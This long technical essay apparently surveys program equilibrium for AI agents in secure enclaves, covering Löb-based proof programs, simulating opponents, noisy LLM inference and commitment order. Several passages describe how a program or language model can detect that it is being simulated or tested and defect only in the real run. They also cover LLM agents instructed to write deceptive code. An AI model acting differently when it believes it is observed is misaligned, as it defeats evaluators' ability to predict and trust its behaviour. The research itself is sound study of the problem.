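Löb showed that a sound system can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true" only for statements p that it can prove anyway, though one might expect it to prove this for any statement. This is a limitation for most statements, but it is useful for a proof-based program because the program's own code guarantees the condition for the statement that it cooperates. If a proof of cooperation exists, the program finds it and cooperates.

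Barasz and colleagues give the derivation for two programs that may be written differently. Let A be "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and B be "program 2 cooperates with program 1". Anyone who reads the two programs can prove that

□A → B and □B → A.

A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, and therefore

□(A and B) → (A and B).

This is the condition in Löb's theorem, so the system proves "A and B". Both programs find their proofs and cooperate. The derivation doesn't assume that the two programs have the same text, and it also works for programs in different languages. They can even use different formal systems, if the systems have enough in common.

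With a limit on proof length, the theorem needs more care. Write □ₖp for "p has a proof of at most k characters", and p[k] for a statement that mentions k, such as "two proof-based programs with limit k both cooperate". In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the bounded theorem is:

if the system proves that □ₖp[k] → p[k] for every k above some k₁, then there is a k₂ such that p[k] has a proof of at most k characters for every k above k₂.

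The proof follows that of the original theorem. Critch and colleagues summarise it for two proof-based programs in roughly these steps.

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for building such sentences.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, and so can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ itself gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
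3. If there is a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, they find it and do cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But this is exactly what Ψ states, so the argument up to this point is a proof of Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The self-reference inside Ψ replaces the endless chain in which each program proves that the other proves that it proves something. The resulting proof has a fixed length, apart from the few characters needed to write the number k, so it fits within the limit once k is large enough.

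Step 2 adds the most proof length in the bounded version, because checking a proof inside the system takes a longer proof. Critch and colleagues assumed that this length grows in proportion to the proof being checked. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their own system, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough. This part took up 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines they wrote in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

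### The equilibrium and its limits

Two proof-based programs with a large enough k are in equilibrium, and each player gets 3. The only higher payoff for player 1 is 5, which requires a program that defects while player 2's program cooperates, and soundness rules this out.

Player 1 can switch to a different cooperative program and still get 3, which isn't possible with the clique program. Critch proved that any two programs will both cooperate if each cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that the other does. The permitted proof length has to grow with the length of the opponent's code, since proofs about long programs are long. In a randomised version, each program tries to prove that the other cooperates with probability at least q and, if it succeeds, cooperates with probability q. Two copies then both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

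However, a proof-based program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects, gets 0 against it. Duclaux and colleagues proved this by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in both programs, which turns each into the other. The two must therefore choose opposite actions, and the proof-based program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. Two copies of the mirror-image program defect on each other, by Löb's theorem with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

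Barasz and colleagues also wanted a program that does better against opponents that always cooperate, since the proof-based program gets 3 against them when it could get 5 by defecting. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot when proofs can be any length, but nobody knows whether it still does when proof length is limited. To show that a proof-based opponent would defect against a program that always defects, PrudentBot has to prove that the opponent's proof search would fail, and Duclaux and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the length of such proofs.

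They also show that a proof of failure can't always fit within the limit of the search that failed. Take a program that cooperates with itself if it finds a proof, within k characters, that it defects, and otherwise defects. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and the proved statement would be false. So the search fails and the program defects. But if every failed search had a proof of its failure within k characters, the program would find a proof that it defects, which contradicts the search's failure. For principals who want their programs to recognise each other, it is safer to have the programs cooperate when they find a proof than when a search for one fails.

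The proof search can also take too long in practice. Going through all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof, and Duclaux and colleagues established their outcomes by reasoning about the programs without running the searches. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs try the Löb proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. An enclave could therefore contain a proof template, fill in the details of the two programs, and check the result.

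### What the enclave has to know

The other program's code has to reach the enclave separately from the quote. If it arrives as machine code, the principals don't need a reproducible build, because the enclave can hash the memory pages it received the way the processor does and compare the result with the quote. Proofs about machine code are longer, but they don't depend on a correct compiler. The code can also be sent encrypted with the key from the handshake. One company's program could then read the other company's code without the first company's staff seeing it, provided the program doesn't leak it.

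The proof also has to hold for every sequence of inputs that the enclave's host might send. In run(π₁‖π₂), the only input is the other program's code, but an SGX enclave depends on its host for everything that comes from outside. To read a file or receive a message, the enclave calls the host's operating system, which can return any data. The host can also deliver a message late, twice or not at all.

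The plain proof-based program fails this test. Suppose player 2's host passes its own enclave a corrupted copy of player 1's quote. The enclave rejects the quote and defects, as it should. So the claim "player 2's enclave cooperates, whatever its host sends" is false, and a sound system can't prove it. The same is true of player 1's enclave, so if each program looks for a proof of this claim about the other, both defect, even when neither host interferes.

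The principals can avoid this problem with a weaker claim. Each enclave checks the other's quote and code, then sends a confirmation under the shared encryption key. It signs no action until it has received the other's confirmation. Each program then searches for a proof that the other enclave, after sending its confirmation, never signs a defection, whatever its host sends. It cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects. The result of the search now depends only on the two programs, because both have already confirmed what they received. If A and B stand for the new claims about the two enclaves, □A → B and □B → A hold again, and Löb's theorem applies as before. The claim still allows a host to stop its enclave before it signs anything.

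### Machine-checked proofs about enclaves

Cerisier, the logic that Rousseau and colleagues built for attested code, shows how far such proofs can go today. It has a rule for what each machine instruction does. To deal with hostile code, they proved a theorem that no program can use memory or keys that nobody gave it access to. The user of the logic states a condition for each enclave of interest and proves that everything the enclave signs meets it. The theorem then guarantees that any message that passes attestation meets the condition, regardless of who launched the enclave or carried the message.

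In their simplest example, the enclave signs only the number 42. If "cooperate" replaced 42, the same proof would show that an attested enclave never signs a defection. The guarantee has the same form as the weaker claim above. The enclave may stop early or run forever, but anything it signs meets the condition.

Rousseau and colleagues' proof about two enclaves that attest to each other also involves a circular dependency. One enclave signs 42, the other signs 43, and the guarantee for each depends on the guarantee for the other. They resolve this with Löb induction, which lets them assume that the statement they are proving holds at later steps of the execution. The rule is related to Löb's theorem, but it involves counting steps of a computation, whereas the bounded version of the theorem involves counting characters of a proof.

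The development takes about 35,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq, but it leaves out much of what two companies would need. The logic has no model of cryptography, which remote attestation would require, and it doesn't support input and output. It also assumes that two different programs never have the same hash, and its processor is a research design, not an Intel or AMD product. Finally, the team wrote its proofs in advance, whereas a proof-based program needs a proof about whichever opponent it meets.

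### Neural networks and small wrappers

It is hard to prove how a neural network will behave, even when the measurement covers every weight. Running a network on one input proves what it does on that input, since anyone can check each step of the calculation. But the other enclave needs a proof that covers every input the host may send, and a language model accepts far more prompts than anyone could run. Duclaux and colleagues see closing the gap between their programs of a few lines and large networks as major unfinished work, and hope that research into how networks work internally will help.

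A principal can avoid the problem by not letting the network choose the action. A short program handles the handshake, the proof search and the signature, while the network does other work, such as writing the messages that accompany the action. The proof then treats the network's output as another untrusted input, much as Cerisier treats hostile code. The safety-filter wrapper discussed earlier does not allow this, because a private agent chooses the action and a second network judges it, so a proof would also have to cover the second network.

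But the principal may have wanted the network for its judgement. A wrapper can leave the network some choice if its code can define exactly what counts as cooperation. If cooperating means delivering at least 100 units at no more than an agreed price, the network can pick the quantity and price, and the wrapper can replace any offer outside those limits. But nobody has a definition of something like "a fair contract" that a short program could check.

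### Language models that write the programs

Another option is to have a language model write an ordinary program before launch and submit only that program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models write such programs and read programs written by others.

For the reading test, the researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. A model saw the code of one strategy and had to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When they removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a random string, o4-mini was still right 84.2% of the time. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

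The models read programs accurately, but their predictions don't give the protection of a proof. The programs in the library were not written to fool the models. An opposing principal could search for a program that the reader misjudges, in which case average accuracy matters less than whether any such program exists. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes, but a principal who relies on a prediction can still get a payoff of 0, which a sound proof rules out.

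For the writing test, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 played ten matches. Before each match, both agents saw the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one in Python. The programs then received each other's current code and played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The pairs also played the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can gain by taking coins that belong to the other. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times.

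A second language model classified what the programs did. Agents with cooperative instructions mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program. Agents with deceptive instructions tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant mainly to mislead a reader. This did not earn them much more than their opponents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate populations in which the more successful type of agent spreads. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over regardless of the starting mix.

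The experiment is weaker evidence about program equilibrium than its setting suggests. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time and moved towards variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move and so can't work in a one-shot game. Each match had ten rounds, so the cooperation that appeared could have come from ordinary reciprocity rather than from reading code.

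Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal verification and left open whether code written by language models could meet machine-checked standards. The work of Duclaux and colleagues a year later is encouraging. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of its Lean code in about two months. The team settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve small programs and showed that the other nine depend on the open question about proof length. Lean's checker verified every proof, so nobody has to trust the models that wrote them. An enclave could apply the same kind of check to a proof about its opponent.

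## Programs that simulate each other, and runs that do not repeat exactly

A proof-based program needs a proof about its opponent, and nobody knows how to produce one for a large neural network. Simulating the opponent is often easier. A program could cooperate if its simulated opponent cooperates and defect otherwise. But this program never finishes against a copy of itself, because each simulation starts another. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a small change that makes the simulations stop.

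### Copying a simulated opponent

With a small probability e, Oesterheld's program cooperates regardless of its opponent's program. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated action.

Suppose both principals submit this program with e = 0.05. Program 1 cooperates at once in 5% of matches and otherwise simulates program 2. The simulated program 2 follows the same rule, so it either cooperates at once or simulates program 1. The chance that the chain reaches d simulations is 0.95ᵈ, which shrinks towards zero as d grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. On average it contains (1 − e)/e = 19 simulations. The innermost program cooperates and each program above it copies that action, so both real programs always cooperate.

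Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, in which tit for tat cooperates unconditionally. Each program further up copies the move its opponent made one level below, just as tit for tat copies its opponent's move from the previous round. He also shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for the one-shot game.

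To see why the pair is an equilibrium, let player 2 switch to a program that cooperates with probability p against the copying program. Player 1's program then cooperates with probability c = e + (1 − e)p. The simulation and the real run of player 2's program use separate random numbers, so the two real actions are independent, and player 2 expects

3pc + 5(1 − p)c + (1 − p)(1 − c).

With e = 0.05, player 2's expected payoff is 3 if its program always cooperates (p = 1), about 2.91 if it cooperates with probability 0.9, and 1.2 if it always defects (p = 0). In that last case player 1 gets 0.95, and player 2 gets slightly more than the 1 it would get by defecting against the clique program. With these payoffs, p = 1 is player 2's best choice as long as e is at most one third. If e is larger, player 2 does better by sometimes defecting.

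In return for this small loss, the program tolerates differences in code. As Cooper and colleagues point out, it responds identically to any two programs that behave identically, so a renamed variable or a different compiler doesn't matter. It is also compatible with the proof-based program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a pair with one program of each kind is a cooperative equilibrium. Let A be "the proof-based program cooperates" and B be "the copying program is certain to cooperate". The copying program either cooperates at once or copies its opponent, so A → B. The proof-based program cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so □B → A. Together these give □B → B, and B follows by Löb's theorem.

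In Filan's podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld suggested a way to avoid the copying program's repetitive work. A program that recognises its opponent as another copying program can draw the length of the chain at random and work out the result without running any simulations. If computation reduces a player's payoff at all, player 1 does slightly better by submitting a program that always cooperates, which gets 3 against the copying program without simulating anything. The saving is trivial when the simulations run a few lines of code, but larger when they require 19 runs of a large language model.

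An enclave also needs a time limit, because the chain of simulations has no maximum length. When time runs out, the program should defect. If it cooperated instead, an opponent could run slowly on purpose and then defect. With room for 1,000 simulations and e = 0.05, two copying programs would reach the limit less than once in 10²² matches.

### Three players and shared random numbers

With three players, the chain of simulations can become a tree. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − e, each simulation starts nearly two more on average. For e = 0.05, the chance that such a tree ever finishes is about 5% according to Cooper and colleagues' bound. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent keeps the tree small, but the simulation may then show player 2 defecting without showing whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

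Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below e. If this count, T, is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs several times, each time dropping a different number of entries from the start of the sequence. The simulated programs get a smaller T, so every branch ends. The top-level program gets a record of what every program did at each earlier step, as in a repeated game, so it can identify which defected first. It also has to store its results, because the same simulations recur. Without storage, the expected running time is infinite when e is small.

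When these programs share random numbers, they have a folk theorem of their own, by which they can sustain any payoffs that players could reach with a shared coin, provided each player gets strictly more than the threat point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem except those that give a player exactly 1. Two enclaves could generate the shared random numbers together over their encrypted channel.

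Without shared random numbers, the programs can sustain fewer outcomes, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the plan is for player 1 to always cooperate and player 2 to cooperate 40% of the time. The expected payoffs are 1.2 for player 1 and 4.2 for player 2, so Tennenholtz's table-based program can sustain this plan. If player 1 switches to a program that defects with a small probability d, player 2's program detects a defection in its simulations with a probability of about d and then punishes. But it uses its own random numbers, so it rarely punishes in the same match in which player 1 actually defects.

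- When player 1 really defects, player 2 is usually still following the plan. Player 1 expects 0.4·5 + 0.6·1 = 2.6, a gain of 1.4.
- When player 2 punishes, player 1 is usually cooperating and gets 0, a loss of 1.2.

Both events have a probability of about d, so player 1 gains about 0.2d overall. With shared random numbers, the defection and the punishment almost always happen in the same match. Player 1 then gets 1 instead of 1.2, and so loses by deviating. A condition that Cooper and colleagues derived for their program rules out every plan of this kind in which player 2 cooperates less than half the time. The condition still allows mutual cooperation, because each player has more to lose from punishment.

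More elaborate simulations can recover some of the lost outcomes, but Cooper and colleagues proved that programs that use their opponents' code only by running it can't recover them all, assuming that the programs don't refuse to halt as a punishment. In their counterexample, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If any two hire lawyers, all three get 9. With shared random numbers, the pirates can sustain full cooperation, because the other two can hire lawyers and hold a defector to 9.

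Without them, suppose pirate 1 defects in three quarters of matches. The others each notice with a probability of at most three quarters, independently of each other and of whether pirate 1 is really defecting in that match. Pirate 1 then expects 10.75 if they respond with lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting, both of which are more than 10.

The proof for all simulation-based programs uses each program's depth, the number of levels of simulation it contains. A pirate can choose a number t and defect only when its own depth is at least t. Another program can notice this only when its own depth is at least t + 1. To deter pirate 1, pirate 2's program must therefore often go deeper than pirate 1's, and the same argument requires the reverse to deter pirate 2. The two requirements can't both hold for every t.

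Cooper and colleagues found an exception for games in which a player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each depending on one player's action. In these games, their folk theorem holds without shared random numbers for payoffs that players can reach by choosing independently. The Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies if each player either takes $1 or gives the other $3. It doesn't qualify with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because defecting then gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

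### Detecting a simulation

All these results assume that a simulated program acts as it would in the real match. In Cooper and colleagues' model, a program receives only code and random numbers, and nothing in them shows whether another program is running it.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes the same assumption explicit in a related model. Before acting, the players watch a joint simulation of their own game, in which the simulated players may watch a further simulation, and so on. If players can't tell simulations from reality, this is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, and cooperation can be stable. If there is only one simulation, the players inside it have nothing to watch. Players who see a simulation therefore know that their game is real and that nobody will react to what they do, so both defect.

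An attested program can easily detect whether it is being simulated. Suppose player 1 submits the copying program, and player 2 submits a program that requests a quote from its processor, defects if the signature is valid, and cooperates if it isn't. Player 1's enclave runs player 2's program as ordinary software and can't produce a valid quote for it, because the enclave doesn't have the processor's signing key. The simulated program therefore cooperates, and player 1's program copies it. Player 2's real program defects, so player 2 gets 5 and player 1 gets 0. The copying program would have done better against a program that always defects.

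Pass and colleagues had a similar problem in their security proofs, where an imaginary simulator has to imitate the honest parties but can't change messages that the processor has signed. They solved it by building a backdoor into the enclave program that lets anyone with the right secret get any output signed. In a program game, player 2 writes the program and profits if the simulator fails, so player 2 has no reason to include a backdoor.

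Kovarik and colleagues argue that AI agents could in principle face indistinguishable simulations, because everything an agent perceives is a stream of bits and a simulator can supply the same bits. A valid signature is an exception, since the simulator can't compute it without the signing key. The simulator could instead edit the program it is running and replace the manufacturer's public key with its own, so that forged quotes pass the check. This would defeat the simple program above, but player 2 could scatter checks throughout a large program, and player 1's enclave would have to find all of them.

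### Launching a second enclave

Player 1 can also simulate player 2's program on real hardware. If player 1 has a suitable processor and the complete program, player 1's host can run the program in a second genuine enclave. The copy has the right measurement, and its quote has a valid signature. The program that defects on a valid quote therefore defects in the simulation too, and player 1's program defects in response.

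If each processor signs quotes under its own identity, the copy can still detect which machine it is running on. Player 2 can then write a program that defects only on player 2's own processor. Anonymous attestation prevents this, because the signature shows that some genuine processor produced the quote but not which one. Pass and colleagues treat anonymous and non-anonymous attestation as variants of their model, since processors differ in which kind they provide.

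Anonymous quotes don't help if the real enclave has a key that the copy lacks. Player 2 can create a key pair, write the public key into the program, and give the private key only to the enclave on its own machine. The program defects if it has the matching private key and cooperates otherwise. Every copy that player 1 launches has the same code and a genuine quote, but not the private key. Player 1 can't give the copy a different key pair, because changing the public key in the code changes the measurement.

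A program may legitimately need such a key, for example to authorise a payment. Player 2 could give the key to the copies too, but then enclaves on player 1's machine could authorise real payments. Kovarik and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with two donors who each want to give only if the other does. If the donors' programs just output a number and a trusted third party makes the payments, the programs cannot tell a simulation from the real run. If the programs log in to their owners' bank accounts, the third party has to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

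The donor example also suggests a remedy. The principals can agree on a public wrapper that handles the quotes and keys and runs a separate decision module, which receives only the two modules' code and some random numbers. Each principal runs the wrapper and includes a hash of their own module in the quote. Each wrapper simulates the other side's module, which has no access to the processor or any secret. This restores the assumption in Cooper and colleagues' model. The principals have to agree on the wrapper in advance, as with a clique program, but they can still write their modules independently.

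If the decision module is a language model, it may recognise a test from the wording of its input. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that developers who want evaluations to predict behaviour in deployment have to allow for systems that understand their circumstances. The wrapper should therefore give both runs input in exactly the same form.

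### Learning the odds but not the action

Even a perfect simulation can't predict an action that depends on fresh random numbers. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator who learns the odds of each action but not the action itself. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the simulator may learn only that the opponent plays each move a third of the time.

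Their main example is a trust game. Alice can lend money to Bob, whose robot then either cooperates or steals it. In thousands of dollars, Alice gets 20 if the robot cooperates, −100 if it steals, and 0 if she doesn't lend. Bob gets 20, 100 and 0 in the same cases. Before deciding, Alice can pay 2 to simulate the robot. If the simulation shows exactly what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which she sometimes simulates and both players do better than without simulation.

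If Alice learns only the odds of cooperation from the simulation, this equilibrium disappears. A robot that cooperates 99% of the time is still worth trusting, so Bob has no reason to submit one that always cooperates. He can lower the odds to 100/120, or about 83%, where Alice expects only to break even on the loan. But then she can't recover the cost of the simulation, so she doesn't run it, and without a simulation she doesn't lend. Kovařík and colleagues proved more generally that learning the odds never makes both players better off if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting and never passes up a response that would be better for both.

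Simulation can help in other games. Suppose Alice can also make a safer loan that earns less, and the robot can't tell which loan she chose. If the robot's cooperation rate drops below about 88%, she switches to the safer loan, which costs Bob money. In one equilibrium, Bob mostly submits a robot that cooperates 88% of the time, and both players profit if simulation is cheap enough.

The copying program avoids the trust game's problem because it copies one simulated action instead of choosing a best response to the odds. Every extra percentage point of defection by the opponent therefore makes it defect almost one percentage point more often. With e = 0.05, an opponent that cooperates 99% of the time has an expected payoff of 2.991 instead of 3. But Alice decides after the simulation, and she still lends when the chance of cooperation is 99%. A principal who could change its program's action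 after the simulation would have the same weakness.

### Language models with varying outputs

Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a concrete computational proof of what a program does. For a language model, this holds only for the simulated run, because the model can give a different output in the real run even with the same weights, prompt and settings.

Language models usually choose words at random from a probability distribution. An operator can set the "temperature" to zero so that the model always picks the most probable word, but in practice outputs still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to rounding and batching. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.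 Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. One user's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and the rest of the text then diverges.

Thinking Machines Lab ran the same prompt 1,000 times. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, standard software produced 80 different completions. After the lab rewrote the affected operations to add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

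The early versions of this remedy were slow. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 61.5% for the original version and about 34% after the team behind SGLang, a widely used inference engine, integrated it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes that integration. On a shared server, one request that requires deterministic output can slow down all the others. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when such a request joined ten ordinary ones already running, because the whole batch had to use the slower operations.

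Newer methods try to avoid this. *LLM-42* generates text at normal speed and then, only for requests that need determinism, checks the text and redoes any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that the computation always has the same shape. The fast standard operations then give a request the same result whatever else is in the batch.

These methods don't make different machines produce the same results. *DiFR* (2025) explains that a verifier can rerun a model and expect identical results if the model, software and device are the same, but real deployments often mix several types of processor and software. Some models also route each word to one of several sub-networks, and that choice can depend on other requests in the batch.

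These conditions are demanding but achievable for two enclaves. The principals can agree on one type of graphics processor, measure the inference software along with the weights, and have the measured program handle one request at a time. A single match needs little throughput, so the slowdown matters less than it does for a company with millions of users. The principals would also have to exchange the weights, since player 1 can't simulate a model without them.

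If the machines differ, the variation could also help a program detect that it is being simulated. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) warns that small differences in a model's output probabilities might reveal a provider's hardware, batch size or load. A decision module that could read its own probabilities might use them to identify whose machine it is running on.

### The copying program with 1% noise

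Suppose each simulated action differs from the program's real action with probability n, independently and equally often in both directions. For a language model, n measures differences in the action, which may be much rarer than differences in the text, since 80 different completions could all end in "cooperate". The value n = 0.01 used here is illustrative and was not measured.

Let c be the probability that a copying program cooperates with another copying program. It cooperates at once with probability e. Otherwise it sees cooperation if the other program cooperates and the simulation is accurate, or if the other defects and the simulation is wrong. Therefore

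c = e + (1 − e)[(1 − n)c + n(1 − c)].

Solving for c gives

c = (e + (1 − e)n) / (1 − (1 − e)(1 − 2n)).

With e = 0.05 and n = 0.01, the probability of cooperation is 0.0595/0.069, or about 86%. A 1% error rate lowers cooperation by 14 percentage points because the average chain has 19 simulations and an error in any of them can pass up to the top.

Each player then expects a payoff of about 2.84. If player 1 switches to a program that always cooperates, player 2's copying program cooperates unless it simulates player 1 and gets the wrong result, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.01. It cooperates 99.05% of the time, so player 1 expects 3 × 0.9905, or about 2.97. Switching gains player 1 about 0.13, so the original pair is no longer an exact equilibrium. The new pair isn't an equilibrium either, because player 2 could get 5 by always defecting.

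A cautious principal may forgo a gain of 0.13, because a program that always cooperates gets 0 if the opponent is a defector. The principals can also reduce the gain by lowering n or raising e, as the table shows.

| e | n | Cooperation between two copying programs | Payoff when both copy | Payoff from always cooperating against a copying program | Copying program's payoff against a program that always defects |
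|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 86% | 2.843 | 2.972 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 98% | 2.981 | 2.997 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 98% | 2.977 | 2.979 | 0.69 |

Raising e to 0.3 almost removes the incentive to switch. It also shortens the average chain from 19 simulations to between two and three, which leaves fewer chances for error. However, it lowers the program's payoff against a real defector. Two principals who expect each other to cooperate might accept that, but a program that meets many strangers might do better with a smaller e and more reproducible software.

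Noise of this kind doesn't affect equality tests. A clique program compares files or hashes without running its opponent, and a file stays the same even when its outputs vary. Computing a hash uses only exact integer operations, so rounding can't change the hash.

The two principals could use a clique program that calls a language model after the check succeeds. If the model defected by mistake 1% of the time and otherwise cooperated, each player's expected payoff would be about 2.99. The mistakes wouldn't trigger punishment, because the programs react to each other's code and not to each other's actions.

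## The order in which programs are chosen and shown

Every equilibrium described so far depends on each principal submitting a program without having seen the other's. The rules of Tennenholtz's model guarantee this, but two enclaves on separate machines start at different times, and one must send its quote first. A principal may therefore see the opposing program while it can still change its own.

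### Four moments in an attested match

A program game treats the submission of a program as a single event. With enclaves, four things happen, possibly days apart.

| Moment | What happens | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | A principal settles on a program | Nothing |
| Launching | The host loads the program and the processor measures it | The measurement, but not the time of launch |
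| Showing | The processor signs a quote and the host sends it | That the quote answers the current nonce |
| Acting | The program outputs an action | The signature on the output |

IETF's *RFC 9334*, the attestation architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, has a similar timeline, with separate entries for creating a value, signing evidence that contains it, appraising the evidence, and performing the operation that follows. It also warns that a value may be much older than the signature over it. The timeline has no entry for when the owner chose which program to run, presumably because a customer who checks a cloud server doesn't care when the cloud company made that choice.

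The order in which programs are chosen matters a lot in a program game, and a nonce doesn't establish it. The nonce shows only that the enclave was running after the other side sent its challenge. The host may have launched the enclave last month, or a second ago after studying the other side's quote, and the new quote looks equally fresh in both cases.

The gap between showing a program and acting matters for systems that can change while they run. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) points out that evidence describes a machine only at the moment of collection. Repeated checks narrow the gap but can't close it. For AI agents, the paper calls for fresh evidence immediately before a high-impact action such as a payment. An enclave has less of this problem if its measurement covers everything that can influence its action,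 but the gap between choosing a program and showing it remains.

### A handshake between fixed programs

Suppose both principals have launched their programs and neither can replace its own. Enclave A sends its quote first, and enclave B's program reads it before B sends anything. B's program can react to information about A's program, as it could in Tennenholtz's model. The actions are still run(π₁‖π₂) and run(π₂‖π₁), whichever quote arrives first. Each principal chose from the same programs as in the simultaneous game, knowing nothing about the other's choice. The payoffs are also unchanged, so the equilibria are the same.

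The actions themselves need a little more care. If A sends its action before B's program has picked one, B's program can respond to what A actually did, and for a randomised program this is more than the code reveals. The enclaves can avoid this by first exchanging hashes of their actions, each combined with a random number, and revealing the actions afterwards. (A host that stops its enclave after seeing the other side's output is a separate problem.)

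One side still has to show its quote first. According to the IETF, an attester may ask for the other side's attestation before it sends its own. If both sides insist on this, neither sends a quote.

*Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to set the order. TLS is the protocol that secures most web traffic. The draft lets each side send its quote with its certificate. It also ties every quote to the current connection, as Imamura's handshake does.

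In TLS, the server sends its certificate before the client does, so the client sees the server's quote first. The draft allows a host to run the connection in ordinary software while the enclave holds only the signing key. A client's host could therefore keep several enclaves running, read the server's quote, and then choose which enclave should answer. The server would get a fresh, valid quote from any of them. This is harmless for ordinary web services, but in a program game it lets the client choose its program second.

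### Choosing after seeing the other program

Suppose player 1's enclave runs the clique program, and player 2 sees its measurement before launching anything. Player 2's best choice is still to run a copy. In any program equilibrium, player 2's program is by definition a best reply to player 1's, so seeing player 1's measurement first gives player 2 no reason to switch.

When the players choose in sequence, the advantage goes to the one whose program is fixed and visible first, here player 1. In the simultaneous game, if player 1 deviates, the program player 2 has already submitted punishes the deviation. If player 2 chooses later, there is no such program, and player 2 can only choose the best response to what player 1 has launched.

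### Extortion

In *Commitment and Extortion*, Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) studied games in which players commit one after another. Each player can make its action depend on the actions of those who commit later, and all commitments are absolutely binding. They call a set of commitments an extortion if each player's commitment is optimal given those made earlier. An extortion can include promises as well as threats.

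With two players, the first to commit chooses a function f that assigns a response f(a) to every action a of the other player. The other player then picks the action a for which the pair (f(a), a) gives it the highest payoff. Harrenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a game between Row and Col, where the first number in each cell is Row's payoff.

| | Col plays left | Col plays right |
|---|---|---|
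| **Row plays top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitments, Col plays left, which is better for Col whatever Row does. Row knows this and plays top, so both get 2. Committing to a single action doesn't help either player. If Col commits to right, Row plays bottom and Col gets 1. If Row commits to bottom, Col plays left and Row gets 1.

Col does better with a conditional commitment to play right if Row plays top and left if Row plays bottom. Row now gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so Row plays bottom and Col gets 3. The threat to play right works only because it is binding. Without a commitment, Row could ignore it, because Col would lose 2 by carrying it out after Row had played top.

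Harrenstein and colleagues give a procedure for finding the best first commitment in any two-player game.

1. Pick the outcome that the first player likes most.
2. For every other action of the opponent, choose the response that hurts the opponent most.
3. If the opponent does at least as well in the chosen outcome as under any of these punishments, stop. Otherwise, try the first player's next-best outcome.

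If Row commits first in the game above, Row first tries for (3, 1). But Col can get at least 2 by playing left, so no threat can make Col accept 1. Row then tries for (2, 2) and secures it by threatening to play top if Col plays right. So the players get (1, 3) if Col commits first and (2, 2) if Row does.

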